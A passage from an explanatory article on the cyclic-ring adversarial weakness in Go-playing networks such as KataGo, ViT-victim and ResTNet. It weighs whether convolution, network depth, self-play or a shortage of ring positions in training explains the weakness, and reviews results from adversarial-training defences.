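The experiment shows by example that a Go program can have the cyclic weakness without a convolutional backbone. Convolution may still contribute to the weakness in programs that use it, because different networks could make the same error for different reasons. Tseng and colleagues go a little further and conclude that CNN architectures "are not the cause", which is true in the sense that convolution cannot explain the weakness in every affected program.

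Wu had blamed convolution together with the scarcity of large rings in training games, and the experiment removed only the convolution. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the remaining candidates are deep learning in general and the training method these programs share, which combines self-play with tree search in the style of DeepMind's program AlphaZero.

### Whether 16 layers are too few

Attention lets any patch use information from any other, but to evaluate a ring of stones the network still has to compute which stones are connected, and those connections run from neighbour to neighbour. ViT-victim may have too few layers to trace them around the whole ring.

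In principle, a vision transformer needs few layers to pass information around a ring of stones. Suppose the first layer gives each stone information from its neighbours, and each later layer adds what has already been gathered at the most distant stones within its reach. Its reach then doubles with each layer, from one step to two, four, eight and sixteen. Five layers would therefore connect the opposite corners of Wu's 20-stone ring, which are ten steps apart, and ViT-victim has 16 layers. But training won't necessarily produce such an efficient procedure.

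Tseng and colleagues found that ViT-victim also misjudges cyclic positions on smaller boards, down to 11×11. An 11×11 board fits into 36 patches, so a ring on it cannot be very long, which makes a shortage of layers a less likely explanation. They still do not rule out that a much deeper ViT or another architecture would solve the problem.

Deeper CNNs are still vulnerable to cyclic attacks. Base-victim has 40 blocks with two convolutions each, enough to pass information 80 steps, or four times round Wu's ring. A 60-block KataGo network from May 2023, which had also trained on cyclic positions, still lost 47% of its games to a new cyclic adversary at 4,096 visits.

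### Parts that ViT-victim shares with KataGo

Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's backbone but kept its input features, output layers and search, any of which could contribute to the vulnerability. For example, the input marks groups with one, two or three liberties, so a network might rely on those marks and never learn to count higher.

Nobody has swapped these parts one at a time. But ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which other developers built, have the weakness too, so a feature found only in KataGo cannot be the common cause.

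The result also depends on a single training run. Another run might produce a ViT with a milder weakness, or none. The finding that a ViT can have the weakness would still hold, but a different outcome would affect any judgment of how much convolution adds to it.

### Self-play and the shortage of rings

In self-play, both players make the same misjudgement. If the network rates large rings as safe, the player who could capture one has no reason to start surrounding it. The ring survives, and the result of the game reinforces the wrong rating. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that plays only against an equal that reasons the same way may explore too little and get stuck with a rule for judging groups that fails on rings.

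They did not test this idea. A direct test would train the same network against different opponents, such as a varied population of programs. They mention methods like this as possible future defences.

A shortage of rings could also cause the fault without self-play, because a network can do well on ordinary games with a shortcut that fails on rings. Wu describes one such shortcut in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A player can judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls at least two of them, the eye is usually false, meaning the opponent can capture some of the stones around it and break it open.

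The shortcut fails for a looping shape called the two-headed dragon. Both of its eyes look false, but the group consists of two chains of stones that each border both eyes, so each chain has the two eyes it needs and the group lives. The shortcut makes this living group look dead, whereas in the cyclic attack the program judges a doomed ring to be safe. In both cases, a rule that works for ordinary groups fails on a loop, and a ViT could learn such a rule as easily as a CNN.

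ViT-victim's trouble with the Flying Dagger opening fits this account, since KataGo's CNNs had the same trouble until Wu added positions from the opening to their training games. In that case the weakness depended on the training games rather than the type of network.

### Training on cyclic positions

If the shortage of rings causes the weakness, adding rings to the training games should help. KataGo's training has included them since December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions based on base-adversary's attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo then defended well against base-adversary, but researchers could still fine-tune new adversaries that beat it.

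Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive defence. Starting from base-victim and base-adversary, they trained the victim against the current adversary, then the adversary against the improved victim, for nine rounds. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. In each round it quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that round's adversary at 256 visits, and it could usually still beat the earlier ones. The final adversary still won 42% of games against the final victim at 65,536 visits.

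The table gives the win rates of cyclic adversaries trained against each network. A dash means Tseng and colleagues list no result for that setting.

| Victim | Training against the attack | Adversary's wins at 4,096 victim visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 victim visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-victim | None | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months of ring positions | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year of ring positions | 65% | 27% |
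| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years of ring positions | 75% | 56% |
| Base-victim after nine rounds | Games against nine successive adversaries | 59% | 42% |
| ViT-victim | None | – | 78% |

Each row has a different adversary, so the rising figures for KataGo do not mean that it became easier to attack. Both defences helped somewhat. Base-victim lost 72% of its games even with ten million visits, while the hardened networks lost between 27% and 56% with 65,536 visits.

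The new attacks on the nine-round victim used rings again. One of these adversaries started from an early version of base-adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, but it still developed one. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds also somewhat weakened the victim's ordinary play. The original base-victim won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits.

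These results count against the simplest self-play explanation, that the program misjudges rings only because its training opponents don't punish the mistake. In nearly a fifth of its training games, the nine-round victim faced an opponent that did punish it, and it learned to handle each version of the attack without learning to judge rings in general. Lack of punishment could still be a large part of the problem, since nine closely related opponents may be too few, and base-victim had already settled into its faulty judgement before the first round.

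Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program. The obstacle is the compute needed to find the attacks, which in their nine rounds was 18 times the compute needed to learn to resist them. Wu, who is less hopeful about adding examples, said in the interview with Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved. A ring can occur with different numbers of inside and outside liberties, different sizes of eye, and three or four groups fighting at once, and some combination will always be missing from the training games. People, by contrast, usually grasp the idea after a few examples.

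All the hardened networks were CNNs, so their failures don't show whether convolution makes it harder to learn a general rule about rings, or whether a transformer would learn more from the same examples.

### A network that mixes convolution and attention

Attention does seem to help against the original attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) describes ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. ResTNet treats every point of the board as its own patch, so the board keeps its full detail as it passes between the two types of block.

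The researchers first compared small networks on 9×9 boards. Against four KataGo networks, a purely convolutional network won 54.6% of its games and a pure transformer won 39.9%. The best mixture won 60.8%. It had two convolutional blocks followed by a transformer block, with that sequence repeated once. They suggest that the network needs convolution for local patterns and attention for the board as a whole.

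For 19×19 boards, the researchers compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one that had seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. Both learned by imitating a million games between strong human players on the server Tygem. They then took 24 positions from base-adversary's games against KataGo, each already containing a ring, and had both networks play base-adversary 30 times from each position. Base-adversary won 70.44% of these games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one.

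Both networks also predicted who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Always answering 0, which favors neither side, would give an error of 1. By this measure, the convolutional network was confidently wrong about many rings. The mixed network did much better, but its error was still no lower than that of always answering 0.

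The difference between the two networks is large, but the paper's error margins of about three percentage points understate the uncertainty. They treat the 720 games per network as independent, even though the games come from only 24 positions. The mixed network is also stronger overall, which may explain part of the gap. It won 60.9% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, while the convolutional network won 53.6%. The paper gives no visit counts for the games against base-adversary.

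Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the network in *ResTNet* as a defence against adversaries. Showing that it is one would require training a new adversary against it. Ju and colleagues tested only the existing adversary and left other adversarial strategies to future research.

An old adversary's low win rate is weak evidence that a new one will also fail, since both ViT-victim and KataGo's hardened networks mostly beat base-adversary but often lost to its fine-tuned successors. The results for ResTNet and ViT-victim are therefore compatible. Attention may make a network less likely to lose to an attack developed against CNNs, while the network remains vulnerable to a variant developed against it. The two results would conflict only if a serious attempt to fine-tune an adversary against ResTNet failed.

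The convolutional network in this comparison learned only from human games, yet it misjudged the rings badly and lost most of its games. This suggests that self-play is not necessary for the weakness either. Large, endangered rings probably seldom decide human games or self-play games, which again points to the shortage of examples as the cause.

The evidence is indirect because Ju and colleagues did not set out to test this. They also started each game with the ring already on the board, so they did not show that base-adversary could get a network trained on human games to form one.

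### KataGo's own transformer networks

KataGo has since moved to transformers. On 29 July 2026, the project released version 1.17.0, the first official version to support them, and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. In late August it uploaded the first transformers to its main training run and began switching self-play to them. In mid-September it reported that training was going well, though training problems were probably keeping the transformers below their full strength. ViT-victim's weakness relative to CNNs was therefore not a general limit of transformers in Go.

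The new networks could help answer the question that the hardened CNNs left open. Their training run was far longer than ViT-victim's, and they have presumably learned from games that start with rings. No one appears to have published a test of them on cyclic positions or against a cyclic adversary.

If a newly trained adversary beat them too, this would be strong evidence that a transformer needs more than long training and extra examples to judge rings reliably. If they withstood the attack, the reason would be harder to identify, because they differ from ViT-victim in design, amount of training and training games. Researchers could narrow down the reason by using the same amount of compute to attack one of KataGo's recent convolutional networks, since that network would have learned from many of the same games.
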